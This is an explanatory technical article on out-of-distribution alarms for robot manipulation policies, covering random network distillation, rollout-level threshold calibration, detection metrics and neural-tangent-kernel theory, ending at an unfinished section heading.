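# Out-of-Distribution Alarms for Robot Policies: Random Network Distillation and Conformal Calibration

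## Robot policies, rollouts and the problem of raising an alarm in time

A robot policy is a function that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Many current policies for manipulation (grasping, inserting, folding) come from imitation learning, in which people steer the robot by remote control and a neural network is trained to reproduce the actions recorded in successful attempts. Such a policy can work well in conditions that resemble the recordings and fail abruptly elsewhere. A runtime failure detector is a second program that runs beside the policy and computes, at each step, a score for how unfamiliar the situation looks or how uncertain the policy's output is. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm can stop the robot, start a safe fallback or call a person. The detector is useful only if it catches most failures early and rarely interrupts a robot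 that would have finished the job.

### From demonstration to rollout

Square is a simulated task from the Robomimic benchmark in which a robot arm picks up a square nut and places it over a peg. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies on 200 human demonstrations of the task and limited each attempt to 400 steps. A rollout is one attempt, from the start until success, failure or the time limit.

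The policy receives an observation made up of camera images and readings of the robot's own position. An encoder network compresses these into a vector, the observation embedding. The Square policy in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) encodes the two most recent observations as 274 numbers. The rest of the network uses this vector to generate an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, discards the rest, and plans again from new images. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps before replanning worked best on most of their tasks. Successive plans became inconsistent when the robot executed far fewer steps, and it reacted too slowly when it executed more.

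Within a chunk the robot moves "open-loop", as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes it, meaning that no new image influences the motion until the robot replans. A detector that works on the policy's inputs and outputs therefore gets new data only once per chunk, at each decision point. At eight steps per chunk, a Square rollout that uses all 400 steps contains 50 decision points. The average successful rollout in Xu and colleagues' tests took 151 steps, or about 19 decision points.

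### Several valid actions for one observation

Demonstrations of the same task can differ. In Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, a person can go around the block on the left or on the right. A network that outputs the average of the demonstrated actions would steer between the two routes, into the block. Diffusion and flow-matching policies avoid this averaging because they refine random noise into an action chunk, and different noise can produce different actions.

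Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, give a compact account of the flow-matching version. In training, one takes a demonstrated action a and a random noise vector z, blends them as ua + (1 − u)z for a random u between 0 and 1, and trains a network b to predict the direction a − z from the blend, u and the observation o. At run time one draws a fresh z and follows the predicted directions from u = 0 to u = 1:

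da_u/du = b_u(a_u | o), starting from a_0 = z.

The endpoint a_1 is the chunk. For a fixed observation, all variation in the output comes from z. A diffusion policy reaches a similar result by removing a predicted amount of noise at each of many iterations, usually adding a little fresh noise each time.

Researchers disagree about how much these policies use this freedom. Chi and colleagues reported that their Push-T policy went left and right about equally often. Pan and colleagues sampled many actions at the point where the two routes are equivalent and found that all of them went to one side. They also replaced the random sample with the average of 64 samples, which should make the policy fail badly if the samples were split between two routes. Success on Push-T fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) similarly found that an ordinary diffusion policy took the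 rarer Push-T route in 2.40% of rollouts and favored the other route more as training went on. These policies seem able to represent several routes but often settle on one.

Sampled action chunks may disagree because the policy has no good action for an unfamiliar scene, or because it has several good ones. According to *MOSS* (2026), when several behaviours are valid, random sampling largely determines which one the policy executes. *MARS Policy* (2026) adds that the need for several options is concentrated at ambiguous decision points in a task. A detection score that treats all spread in the actions as uncertainty is therefore likely to rise at those points, even when the rollout is going well.

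### How small errors lead somewhere new

A policy's own errors can also lead it into unfamiliar situations, even when nothing in its surroundings has changed. If the gripper closes a few millimetres from where a demonstrator would have closed it, the nut may hang at a tilt. The next image then shows something that few demonstrations contain, and the next prediction is probably worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study this compounding error problem, in which the error during execution far exceeds the error measured on the demonstrations. They prove that for smooth, deterministic policies the ratio between the two can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a physical system that damps out disturbances by itself. Earlier theory had found at most polynomial growth for discrete choices, such as chess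 moves.

Current policies avoid part of this problem. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy drifted less than plain regression, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the drift further. Zhang and colleagues proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent the exponential growth when the system is open-loop stable, meaning roughly that two copies of the robot that start slightly apart end up in the same state if given the same commands. An arm under position control nearly meets this condition because a fast low-level controller pulls it toward each commanded position, but the condition fails when a nut is sliding out of the gripper.

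### Out-of-distribution detection, for one input and for a rollout

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data used to train the policy or the detector. For single inputs, a detector computes a score s(x) that should be low when x resembles the training data and high otherwise, and flags x when s(x) > γ, where γ is a chosen threshold.

In a rollout, inputs arrive one after another, each depends on the robot's earlier actions, and the detector must give an answer at every decision point. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) defines the detector as a function F that takes all observations and action chunks up to step t and returns 0 or 1. A 1 is a prediction that the policy, if left running, will not complete the task within the time limit. The first 1 flags the whole rollout. The decision at t may use only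 information available by t, and *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also excludes features that are still being computed at that point.

Agia (2026) argues in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that testing each input separately is not enough, because failures in closed-loop control arise from many errors that are correlated over time. A robot can also fail without moving erratically, by stalling or by placing an object in the wrong location with steady motions. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* that in some failures no single frame looks unusual, but the transition between frames does. Their tests include a frozen camera, where each frame looks ordinary but the frames never change.

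### The pipeline

Most detectors of this kind share one chain of operations:

input → score → aggregation over time → threshold → alarm.

The input at step t is the observation embedding O_t, the action chunk A_t, or both. A score function reduces it to a single number s_t. Random network distillation, which measures how badly a trained network reproduces the output of a fixed random one, is one such function. The next operation combines recent scores, for instance by adding up the last w of them:

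η_t = s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−w+1),

where t here counts decision points. With w = 1 the detector uses the current score alone. A larger w makes it less sensitive to a single odd image, which a policy can often survive, at the price of a slower response. Finally the detector compares η_t with a threshold γ_t, which may be constant or may change over the rollout, and raises the alarm at the first t for which η_t > γ_t. Conformal prediction, which works from the ranks of scores in held-out successful rollouts, is the usual way to set γ_t.

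The parts are largely interchangeable, which let Xu and colleagues compare different scores under the same type of threshold. In one of their Square rollouts, the alarm worked as intended. The score stayed under the threshold while the arm carried the nut, then jumped and set off the alarm when the nut slipped from the gripper.

### Novelty and failure are different things

The score measures novelty or uncertainty, and the designer hopes that this coincides with failure, which nothing in the pipeline measures directly. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases, shown here for Square.

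| | Rollout succeeds | Rollout fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar conditions** | The nut lands on the peg in a standard scene. An alarm would be false. | The nut slips in a standard scene. An alarm is needed, although the scene gave no warning. |
| **Novel conditions** | Someone has moved the camera and the nut still lands on the peg. An alarm would be false, however novel the images. | Someone has moved the camera and the gripper misses. An alarm is needed. |

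Failures under familiar conditions and successes under novel ones are both common. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a flow-matching policy failed in 10% of 1,000 Square rollouts under familiar conditions. In Can, a related task of moving a drink can between bins, the policy still succeeded 84% of the time when they shifted the camera up by 10 cm during the rollout.

In Agia's results for a simulated task in which two robots close a box, the policy succeeded in 41% of rollouts when the boxes had unfamiliar dimensions. Three detectors that compared image embeddings with those from earlier successful rollouts flagged every rollout with these boxes, whether it succeeded or failed. With familiar boxes, the same detectors had flagged no more than 5% of successes. These pure novelty detectors reliably detected the new boxes, but their alarms could not be used to predict which rollouts would fail.

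Römer and colleagues turn the four cases into a test for scores. A useful score should be lowest for familiar successes, then rise through novel successes and familiar failures to novel failures. The hard part is scoring familiar failures higher than novel successes. Novelty scores can detect failures under familiar conditions because "familiar" describes the conditions the experimenter set up, not every image that follows. A rollout that begins in a standard scene may produce very unusual images once the nut is on the floor. But if the images become unusual only then, the scores may detect the failure only after the damage is done.

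### Why some detectors train on successes only

An alternative is to train a classifier on collected failures, and most detectors before 2025 did rely on failure data for training, according to Xu and colleagues. Their own detector learns only from successes, as do those of Römer and colleagues, Agia, and Huang and colleagues. Provoking failures on a physical robot can damage the robot or its surroundings. Failures also vary widely. A single Square policy, for example, dropped the nut early, dropped it late, never picked it up, and set it on the peg at several different tilts. Xu and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on some kinds of failure may not recognise others. They point to an earlier project in which a robot reset itself between attempts but still needed about 2,000 trajectories. Successful examples already exist as demonstrations, and a few more rollouts of the finished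 policy supply the rest. Römer and colleagues used 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each physical one.

Data from successes can support a bound on false alarms but not on missed failures, as Römer and colleagues and Agia both acknowledge. Evaluation still requires failures, so although Huang and colleagues trained and calibrated without any, they tested on 90 that occurred naturally and 230 that they induced.

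### Why the threshold must cover the whole rollout

Suppose an engineer sets the threshold so that in a successful rollout each decision has a 1% chance of a false alarm. That sounds strict. But one alarm at any point is enough to interrupt the robot, and there are many points. If the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 decisions would be

1 − 0.99^50 = 0.395,

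or 39.5% per rollout. Holding the figure to 5% would require a false-alarm chance of about 0.1% at each decision.

Real decisions are correlated, so the true figure differs. Consecutive images of the same scene look much alike, and a rollout with slightly unusual lighting may score high from start to finish. False alarms then cluster in a few rollouts, and the share of affected rollouts is lower than independence implies. That share can range from 1%, if all 50 decisions in a rollout trigger false alarms together, to 50%, if no two false alarms ever fall in the same rollout. Because the correlation is unknown in advance, a per-decision rate is therefore very little help in predicting how often the robot will stop. A practical solution is to calibrate on whole rollouts, for instance by recording the highest score that each held-out successful rollout reached and setting the threshold so that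 only a permitted share α of new successful rollouts should exceed it at any step.

### How to measure a detector

The standard metrics are also computed per rollout. The detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of failed rollouts flagged at any step. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts flagged at any step. The true-negative rate (TNR) is one minus the false-alarm rate, and balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR.

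Suppose 90 of 100 Square rollouts succeed, and a detector flags 8 of the 10 failures and 9 of the successes. Its detection rate is 0.8, its false-alarm rate is 0.1, and its balanced accuracy is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 90 of the 100 rollouts correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as chance.

Balanced accuracy can exceed 0.5 even for an alarm that fires at random, because successful rollouts stop at success, while failed ones often run to the time limit and so offer more occasions for an alarm. A random alarm with a 1% chance of firing at each decision would flag about 17% of successes that last 19 decisions and 39.5% of failures that last 50, for a balanced accuracy of 0.61. Li and colleagues examine how much this effect contributes to published results.

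Balanced accuracy also doesn't measure how early an alarm is raised. Detection time does, and it is the time of the first alarm, given in steps or as a fraction of the maximum rollout length. Römer and colleagues compute it only for failures that the detector caught. Detection time has to be compared with something, such as the length of a typical successful rollout. One detector that Xu and colleagues tested on Square raised its alarms at step 352 on average, about 200 steps after a typical successful rollout would have ended.

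Römer and colleagues proposed timestep-wise accuracy (TWA), which combines accuracy and detection speed in one number. It is balanced accuracy, except that a detected failure counts as one minus its normalised detection time instead of 1. A failure flagged at step 30 of 100 counts as 0.7, one flagged at step 90 counts as 0.1, and a missed failure counts as 0. If all 8 detected failures in the example above were flagged at 30% of the maximum length, TWA would be (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.73. A detector that flags every rollout at the first step has a TWA of 0.5, as does one that waits until the last possible step and then classifies every rollout correctly.

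However, TWA counts from the start of the rollout, not from when something goes wrong. If the nut slips at step 80 of 100, a detector that responds instantly scores 0.2, and it could score higher only by raising the alarm while the nut was still secure. The score is therefore misleading unless the slip has early signs. Huang and colleagues instead measure delay from the onset of the failure, which must be known for each failed rollout. Their wrist-camera detector had an average delay of 0.98 seconds for the failures it caught.

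## How random network distillation scores novelty

Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks that receive the same input. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network is trained to reproduce the target's output on familiar data. This training gives the predictor little information about the target's output on unfamiliar inputs, so the two networks' outputs usually differ there. The size of the difference is the novelty score.

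### The algorithm

Write g for the target, f for the predictor and x for the input, which may be an image, an observation embedding or an action chunk. Both networks output a vector of m numbers. An engineer builds the detector in five steps:

1. Draw the weights of g at random and freeze them.
2. Draw separate random starting weights for f.
3. Collect familiar inputs x_1, …, x_n, which for a robot usually come from successful attempts.
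4. Adjust the weights of f by gradient descent to minimise the average of ‖f(x_i) − g(x_i)‖² over these inputs.
5. Freeze f as well, and score each new input by s(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖².

Distillation means training one network to copy another. The copied network has usually learned something useful, but in RND its outputs are meaningless. They serve only as training targets for the predictor, and running g gives the correct target for any input.

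Implementations differ on whether to square the error. Xu and colleagues square it, while Römer and colleagues both train on and report the plain distance ‖f(x) − g(x)‖. Squaring doesn't change which of two inputs scores higher, but it can change which of two sums is larger when a detector adds up scores over several decisions. For example, distances of 0, 0 and 3 sum to 3, which is less than the 3.6 from three distances of 1.2. After squaring, the sums are 9 and 4.32, so the order reverses. Squaring therefore gives a single spike more weight relative to a moderate rise that persists.

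### Origin as a reward for exploration

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced the method for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In some video games rewards are so rare that an agent pressing buttons at random almost never finds one. An exploration bonus helps by adding a second reward to the game's own:

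r_t = e_t + i_t,

where e_t comes from the game and i_t is high in states the agent has seldom visited. If a game had only a few states, one could count the visits n to each and pay a bonus of 1/√n. But most video game screens appear at most once, so Burda and colleagues used the RND error in place of a count.

Older bonuses often rewarded errors in predicting the next observation, which can trap an agent in front of anything random. The standard example is a television showing static, where the next frame is always unpredictable. Burda and colleagues give four reasons a prediction error can be large: the predictor has seen few similar examples, the target is random, the predictor lacks the information or capacity to match the target, or training did not reach the best fit. Only the first indicates novelty. RND removes the randomness by using a deterministic target, and it removes the capacity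 problem if the predictor can represent that target, but incomplete training can still inflate the error.

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards may be hundreds of actions apart. The RND agent reached an average score of 8,152, against 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next observation scored 400. It kept moving back and forth between two rooms because the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so the agent could never predict which room it would be in next.

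RND's bonus responded to rare events in the game, including successes, which is a difficulty for alarms. Over one episode, it spiked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, but also when the agent passed a difficult obstacle or picked up an object. Some agents kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull after they had collected all the rewards they could reliably reach. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach.

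An exploration bonus and an alarm also need different training schedules for the predictor. The bonus should fade as a place becomes familiar, so the predictor keeps learning throughout. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (Yardımcı and Çoğurcu, 2026) uses RND this way on a simulated robot policy that follows language instructions and continues to learn by trial and error. A high novelty score increases the random noise in the policy's actions, and the predictor trains again in every round, so the same input gets a different score later. If the predictor kept training in an alarm with a fixed threshold, a failure that happened often enough would become familiar and stop triggering the alarm. Researchers who build these alarms therefore freeze the predictor before they set the threshold.

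### The digit experiment and the perfect-copy objection

Burda and colleagues tested the basic idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained the predictor on zeros mixed with one other digit, varying the share of the other digit while keeping the total number of images constant. The zeros stood for states visited many times and the other digit for a rarely visited one. The predictor's error on new images of the rarer digit fell steadily as the number of training examples of that digit rose. RND thus gave something close to a count of similar training examples, even though none of the test images had appeared in training.

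Burda and colleagues also raised an objection to their own method. A sufficiently powerful training procedure might make the predictor match the target network on every input, and the error would then be zero even for novel inputs. They answered that this did not happen with standard gradient-based training in their digit experiment, where learning to copy the target on thousands of images of zeros did not teach the predictor to copy it on other digits. That is good evidence for networks and data of this kind, but it doesn't guarantee the same result for every architecture.

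### A linear example

A small example shows why gradient descent can stop before the predictor becomes a perfect copy of the target. Each input is a pair of numbers (x1, x2), and each network outputs a weighted sum of them. The target has weights (2, −1), so g(x) = 2x1 − x2. The predictor starts with weights (0.5, 0.3). The training inputs are (1, 0) and (2, 0).

Write w1 and w2 for the predictor's weights. The gradient of the average squared error is

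- for w1: 2(w1 − 2) × (1² + 2²)/2 = 5(w1 − 2)
- for w2: 0, because x2 is 0 in both training inputs.

With a learning rate of 0.1, each update moves w1 half of the remaining way to 2, from 0.5 to 1.25, then 1.625, then 1.8125 and so on. The second weight stays at 0.3. The trained predictor is therefore f(x) = 2x1 + 0.3x2, and the score for any input is

s(x) = (f(x) − g(x))² = (1.3x2)² = 1.69x2².

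| Input | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), in the training data | 2.25 | 0 |
| (2, 0), in the training data | 9 | 0 |
| (0, 1), new direction | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| (1, 1), partly new direction | 0.04 | 1.69 |
| (10, 0), far away in a familiar direction | 225 | 0 |

The score at (0, 1) was already 1.69 before training. Training removed the disagreement wherever the data could correct it and left the rest of the predictor's random initialization unchanged. The perfect copy that Burda and colleagues worried about, a predictor with weights (2, −1), would fit the training data just as well and score zero everywhere. Gradient descent does not find it here because the data contain no information about the second weight.

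The input (10, 0) is five times as large as anything in the training data, but its score is zero because the predictor matches the target everywhere on the line through both training inputs. An input can therefore be far from the training data and still get a low score. Because deep networks have nonlinear layers, they rarely extrapolate this exactly, but they can still match the target on some unfamiliar inputs.

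The score in this example also depends on where the predictor happened to start. If it had started at (0.5, −0.9), the score at (0, 1) would have been 0.01 instead of 1.69, with the same target and training data.

### Scoring observations and actions together

On a robot, the designer must choose what to feed into the two networks, and the score can respond only to what that input contains. Xu and colleagues include RND among the scores in FAIL-Detect, their failure-detection framework. Their networks take the action chunk A_t and the observation embedding O_t together:

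s_t = ‖f(A_t, O_t) − g(A_t, O_t)‖².

For the Square task, the input has 160 numbers for the actions and 274 for the observation embedding. For folding a real towel with two arms, it has 320 for the actions and 4,176 for the observation. The researchers use the same type of network as the policy, at a quarter of its size in simulation and at full size on the physical robots, where they found that the full size improved performance. They train it on the same demonstrations as the policy.

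Scoring the image and action together can reveal an ordinary action taken in the wrong place. Every successful Square rollout includes an image of the nut halfway across the table and an action that opens the gripper above the peg. If the policy opens the gripper halfway across the table, a score based on the image alone or the action alone could stay low, even though the predictor has never trained on that pair.

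The joint input has drawbacks too. Because the policy samples its actions, the same image can receive different scores. The predictor also trains on human-demonstrated actions but scores the policy's actions, so if the policy moves in a slightly different style, the score may rise even in good rollouts. Setting the threshold from the policy's own successful rollouts corrects for this only if the rise is constant.

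Some parts of a high-dimensional input may also have no effect on the score. Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple robot state, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on the images. Such a score may respond well when the gripper closes on nothing but be much less sensitive to a tilted nut held in a normal grip.

### Scoring the plan

*ReDiffuser* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies RND to the decisions that a diffusion model generates in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Because a diffusion model samples at random, some of its plans are worse than others, and it gives no measure of which to trust. The paper trains a confidence function based on RND to judge how reliable each sampled decision is. It then uses this function in two planning procedures, one that adapts how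 far ahead it plans and another that also considers a plan's estimated value.

*Curiosity-Diffuser* (2025) uses the score during sampling. An RND module measures how well a generated trajectory matches the training data, with lower error meaning a closer match. At each denoising step, the system adjusts the unfinished trajectory slightly in the direction that lowers this error, a technique known as classifier guidance.

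Both systems use the score to help choose a better plan, whereas an alarm has to detect whether even the chosen plan will fail. When every available plan is bad, picking the one with the lowest RND error still returns a plan, and only a threshold can show that none is acceptable. A score that depends on the motion alone also cannot detect motions that look familiar but are useless in the current scene, such as a smooth reach toward a place where the nut used to be.

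According to Römer and colleagues, ReDiffuser suits policies that receive a compact state, such as positions and velocities, but it cannot handle camera images. They adapted its RND model to action chunks to compare it with their own detector, and called the adapted version RND-A.

### Scoring the observation embedding

Römer and colleagues' score, RND-OE, uses only the observation embedding (OE). It is one half of FIPER, their failure predictor, which raises an alarm only if the actions also show uncertainty. Both RND networks take the embedding O_t as input. The policy's encoder stays frozen, so training the detector does not change the policy.

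The size of the embedding depends on the task, from 64 numbers for Push-T to 512 for folding a rope into a pretzel shape. The rest of the design is the same everywhere. With d for the size of the embedding, the layers are

- target: d → 1024 → 2048 → 4096 → m
- predictor: d → 1024 → 2048 → 4096 → 2048 → 1024 → m.

The target has four fully connected layers and the predictor has six. Römer and colleagues made the predictor larger so that it could approximate the target well on familiar data. For an embedding of 128 numbers, the target has about 10.6 million weights before its output layer and the predictor has about 21.1 million. The extra capacity addresses a problem Burda and colleagues described, where the error stays high because the predictor cannot represent the target. It also makes a closer copy of the target possible in principle, although the linear example shows that capacity alone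 does not determine which copy training finds.

The table compares the settings with those of the RND score in FAIL-Detect. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each weight update.

| | FAIL-Detect, simulation | FAIL-Detect, physical robots | RND-OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Actions and observation embedding | Actions and observation embedding | Observation embedding |
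| Training data | Demonstrations | Demonstrations | 50 successful rollouts in simulation, 10 on physical robots |
| Epochs | 200 | 2,000 | 250 |
| Batch size | 128 | 512 | 256 |
| Optimiser | Adam | Adam | AdamW, weight decay 0.00001 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001, constant | 0.0001, constant | 0.0001, falling along a cosine curve |

RND-OE also sets aside a tenth of its data for validation. Its training set can be extremely small. In PushChair, a mobile robot pushes a chair under a table, and a rollout has eight decision points on average, so ten rollouts provide only about 80 embeddings. These fit in one batch, so each epoch makes one update, and a network with over 20 million weights gets only about 250 updates in 250 epochs. In Sorting, a simulated task in which a robot pushes blocks into boxes, 50 rollouts provide around 2,350 embeddings and training takes roughly 2,250 updates.

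RND can work with so little data only because the encoder has already learned to extract features from images. Römer and colleagues also tried RND on the raw images and found that the embeddings worked significantly better. They argue that the encoder discards details that don't affect the task because it was trained together with the policy. A score on raw images may respond to sensor noise or a change in the background. RND's deterministic target doesn't prevent this, because the randomness is in the input.

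The detector scores only the encoder's embedding, so two scenes with the same embedding get the same score, however much they differ. This is desirable for a new tablecloth, which the policy can safely ignore. It is a problem if the encoder never learned to represent something that was always absent from the demonstrations, such as a person's hand between the gripper and the nut. The policy would then ignore the hand, and the detector would give no warning.

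An embedding also describes only the current observation or, at most, the last few images. Römer and colleagues used a single observation in all but one of their tasks. A robot that stalls in an ordinary-looking position can therefore keep a low score until the time limit. In the pretzel task, they rotated the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent but not how it looked in the first image, so no score based on observations could have detected the change from that image. The difference became visible only when the robot put one end down and the rope sprang back toward its original shape.

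Finally, RND-OE does not depend on the actions. If the policy samples a bad action in a familiar scene, the score can rise only after the action has changed the scene. Römer and colleagues give this as a reason to add a second score computed from the actions.

### Output size, scaling and training length

Increasing the number of outputs m makes the score depend less on the random initialization. Suppose each output behaves like an independent copy of the linear example, and the initial difference between predictor and target in the new direction follows a normal distribution with mean zero. With one output, about 8% of initializations would give a score below one hundredth of the average, making a new input look familiar. With ten outputs, the chance is below one in a hundred million. The standard deviation of the score relative to its average is √(2/m), which is 141% for one output and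 14% for 100. Real outputs share their hidden layers and are not independent, so a larger m reduces the variation by less than this formula suggests.

Input scale matters more in RND than in most neural networks because the target network is untrained and cannot adapt its weights to very large or very small inputs. Burda and colleagues warn that without normalisation the target's outputs may vary little between inputs and so carry little information about them. They gave both networks the same normalised input, which they computed by subtracting a running average from each dimension, dividing by its running standard deviation, and limiting the result to the range from −5 to 5.

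Because of the limit, a sensor reading 50 standard deviations from normal is indistinguishable from one at 5. The input still looks unusual, but the alarm can't measure how unusual it is. Dimensions that hardly varied in the training data also need care, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns a trivial change into an extreme one.

One can also normalise the score itself. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu subtract a running average from the RND error, divide by its standard deviation, and treat a state as novel when the result exceeds 1.28, a threshold that about 10% of normally distributed scores would pass. They ignore the signal until the statistics cover at least 512 observations. Running statistics suit a policy that is still learning, but in an alarm they would adjust to a slow deterioration, and the alarm would come to treat it as normal. A threshold taken from held-out rollouts avoids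 this problem because it is already on the same scale as the errors from that pair of networks, so the scale itself doesn't matter.

If training stops too early, the detector can score a familiar input as more novel than a new one. In the linear example, w1 is 1.25 after one update, so the score at the familiar input (2, 0) is (2.5 − 4)² = 2.25, higher than the 1.69 at the new input (0, 1). After two updates, the familiar score falls to 0.56 and the order is correct.

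When data are scarce, training for longer can make familiar situations outside the training set look slightly novel. A predictor with millions of weights can fit 80 embeddings very closely but do less well on the embeddings of a new successful rollout. This is one reason to calibrate the threshold on rollouts that the predictor has not trained on. Römer and colleagues used the same rollouts for training and calibration and said this worked well in their experiments, but they acknowledged that their guarantee on false alarms strictly requires separate sets.

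### Variation between training runs

Two RND detectors built the same way will differ because their networks start with different random weights. *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control* (2023) used RND to judge how far to trust a learned controller that steers an agent toward a goal. It applied one pair of networks to the agent's state and another to features extracted from that state, and traced problems with the uncertainty estimates to the networks' initial parameters.

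Römer and colleagues repeated their experiments with five random seeds. On PushChair, RND-OE had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.14. Nearly all of the variation came from false alarms. The detection rate was 0.98 ± 0.03, while the true-negative rate was 0.61 ± 0.30. At one standard deviation below the mean true-negative rate, the detector would interrupt 69% of successful attempts, and at one standard deviation above, it would interrupt 9%.

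Part of this variation comes from the small test set. PushChair had 20 test rollouts, of which about 13 succeeded, so a single rollout changes the true-negative rate by almost 0.08. But all seeds faced the same 20 rollouts, and a flow-based score trained on the same data had a standard deviation in accuracy of only 0.02. The small amount of data therefore cannot explain the whole difference between the two methods, and RND's dependence on two sets of random weights is a plausible cause. RND-OE varied less with 50 training rollouts, by 0.02 on Sorting and 0.06 on Stacking, a block-stacking task. The additional training data may have helped, but these tasks also had larger test sets, of 400 and 800 rollouts.

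An average over five seeds therefore doesn't reliably predict how the one detector an engineer installs will perform. The engineer can measure that detector's false-alarm rate on new successful rollouts and discard the detector if the rate is too high, but needs failed rollouts to test whether it detects failures.

### Cost compared with ensembles and repeated sampling

An ensemble trains several versions of a model and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Each added version increases the compute needed for training and running the ensemble. Burda and colleagues point out that RND resembles an ensemble whose members are the network's individual outputs and share most of their weights, so one pair of networks can replace many. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison because of the compute required and because earlier work had found that RND performed better.

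RND-OE adds especially little computation at run time because the policy already computes the observation embedding. For an embedding of 128 numbers, the two networks add about 32 million multiplications per decision, plus those in their output layers. RND on actions and observations requires more computation because its networks resemble the policy, but each runs only once per decision. A diffusion policy runs its network at every denoising step, which is 100 times per decision in three of the tasks Römer and colleagues used.

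Methods that sample many action chunks take far more computation. STAC, a detector that Agia and colleagues proposed in 2024, samples a batch of plans at every decision and compares the overlapping parts of successive plans. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it used 256 samples and took 1.45 seconds per decision on Square. Their own flow-based score took 0.04 seconds with a network a quarter of the policy's size. RND evaluates two networks of that size, so its running time should be of the same order. If the robot has to wait for the detector, a typical successful rollout with 19 decision points would take about 28 seconds longer with STAC and under one second longer with the flow-based score. Xu and colleagues did not run STAC on their physical robots because it was too slow.

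RND's main drawback is the work it requires before deployment. Römer and colleagues list the need to train a separate model as a limitation of RND-OE, and engineers may have to repeat that training. If they later retrain the policy together with its encoder, the same scene will produce a different embedding. The old predictor will then give high scores to familiar scenes, and they will have to rebuild both the detector and its threshold.

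## What the distillation error measures and when it misses novelty

RND has no built-in measure of distance or probability, and for several years the main reason to trust its score was that it worked in experiments. Two theoretical papers from 2026 analyse the score for very wide networks. One shows that it matches the disagreement within an ensemble. The other explains why it can stay low for inputs that are far from every training example.

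### How training at one input changes the output at another

Gradient descent corrects a network's output at one input by adjusting weights that also affect its output elsewhere. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how strongly this links two inputs. For a network f, it is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

A correction at x′ also changes the output at x if Θ(x, x′) is large, but not if it is zero. In the linear example, the kernel between the training input (1, 0) and the new input (0, 1) is zero, so training never changed the score at (0, 1).

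In a network of ordinary size, the kernel drifts during training because it depends on the weights. The wider the layers, the less each weight has to move to fit the data. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant throughout training and no longer depends on which random weights the network started with. The outcome of training then has an exact formula. Write e₀(x) for the difference between predictor and target before training, and X for the set of training inputs. After training to convergence, the difference is

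e(x) = e₀(x) − A_x e₀(X), where A_x = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹.

A_x contains one weight per training input, so the second term is a weighted sum of the initial errors at those inputs. At a training input, this sum equals the initial error, so the final error is zero. If the kernel is zero between an input and every training input, all the weights are zero and the initial error is unchanged.

### The match with ensemble disagreement

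The members of a deep ensemble train on the same labelled data and differ only in their random starting weights. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, compared the variance of the members' predictions with the RND error in the infinite-width limit. There, a trained ensemble member with initial output f₀ and training labels Y predicts

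f(x) = A_x Y + [f₀(x) − A_x f₀(X)].

The first term is the same for every member, so all disagreement comes from the bracket. The bracket has the same form as the RND error, with f₀ in place of e₀. But e₀ is the difference between two independent random networks, which has twice the variance of one. If the predictor, the target and the ensemble members all share one architecture, the expected squared RND error per output is therefore

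E[e(x)²] = 2 × (ensemble variance at x).

Zanger and colleagues omit the 2 from this relation in their corollary for networks with one output, although the proof divides by 2. They include it in their theorem for several outputs, which agrees with the derivation above. The constant makes no difference to a calibrated alarm.

The variance depends on where the training inputs lie but not on their labels, so RND estimates how much networks would disagree at x regardless of what they were learning to predict. A score computed from observation embeddings can't reflect whether the demonstrators acted consistently in a situation or whether the policy learned their actions well, so it can be low in a familiar scene where the policy is bad.

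Zanger and colleagues prove that, for a pair of networks with m outputs each, the outputs become independent in the infinite-width limit, even though they share all their hidden layers. The score averaged over outputs then follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, and half the score has the same distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble of m + 1 separately trained networks. The relative spread is therefore exactly √(2/m) in this limit, or 12.5% for 128 outputs, and about 95% of random initializations would give a score between 0.77 and 1.26 times the mean. One predictor with 128 outputs would estimate the ensemble variance as precisely as 129 separately trained networks.

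### A target that gives a Bayesian posterior

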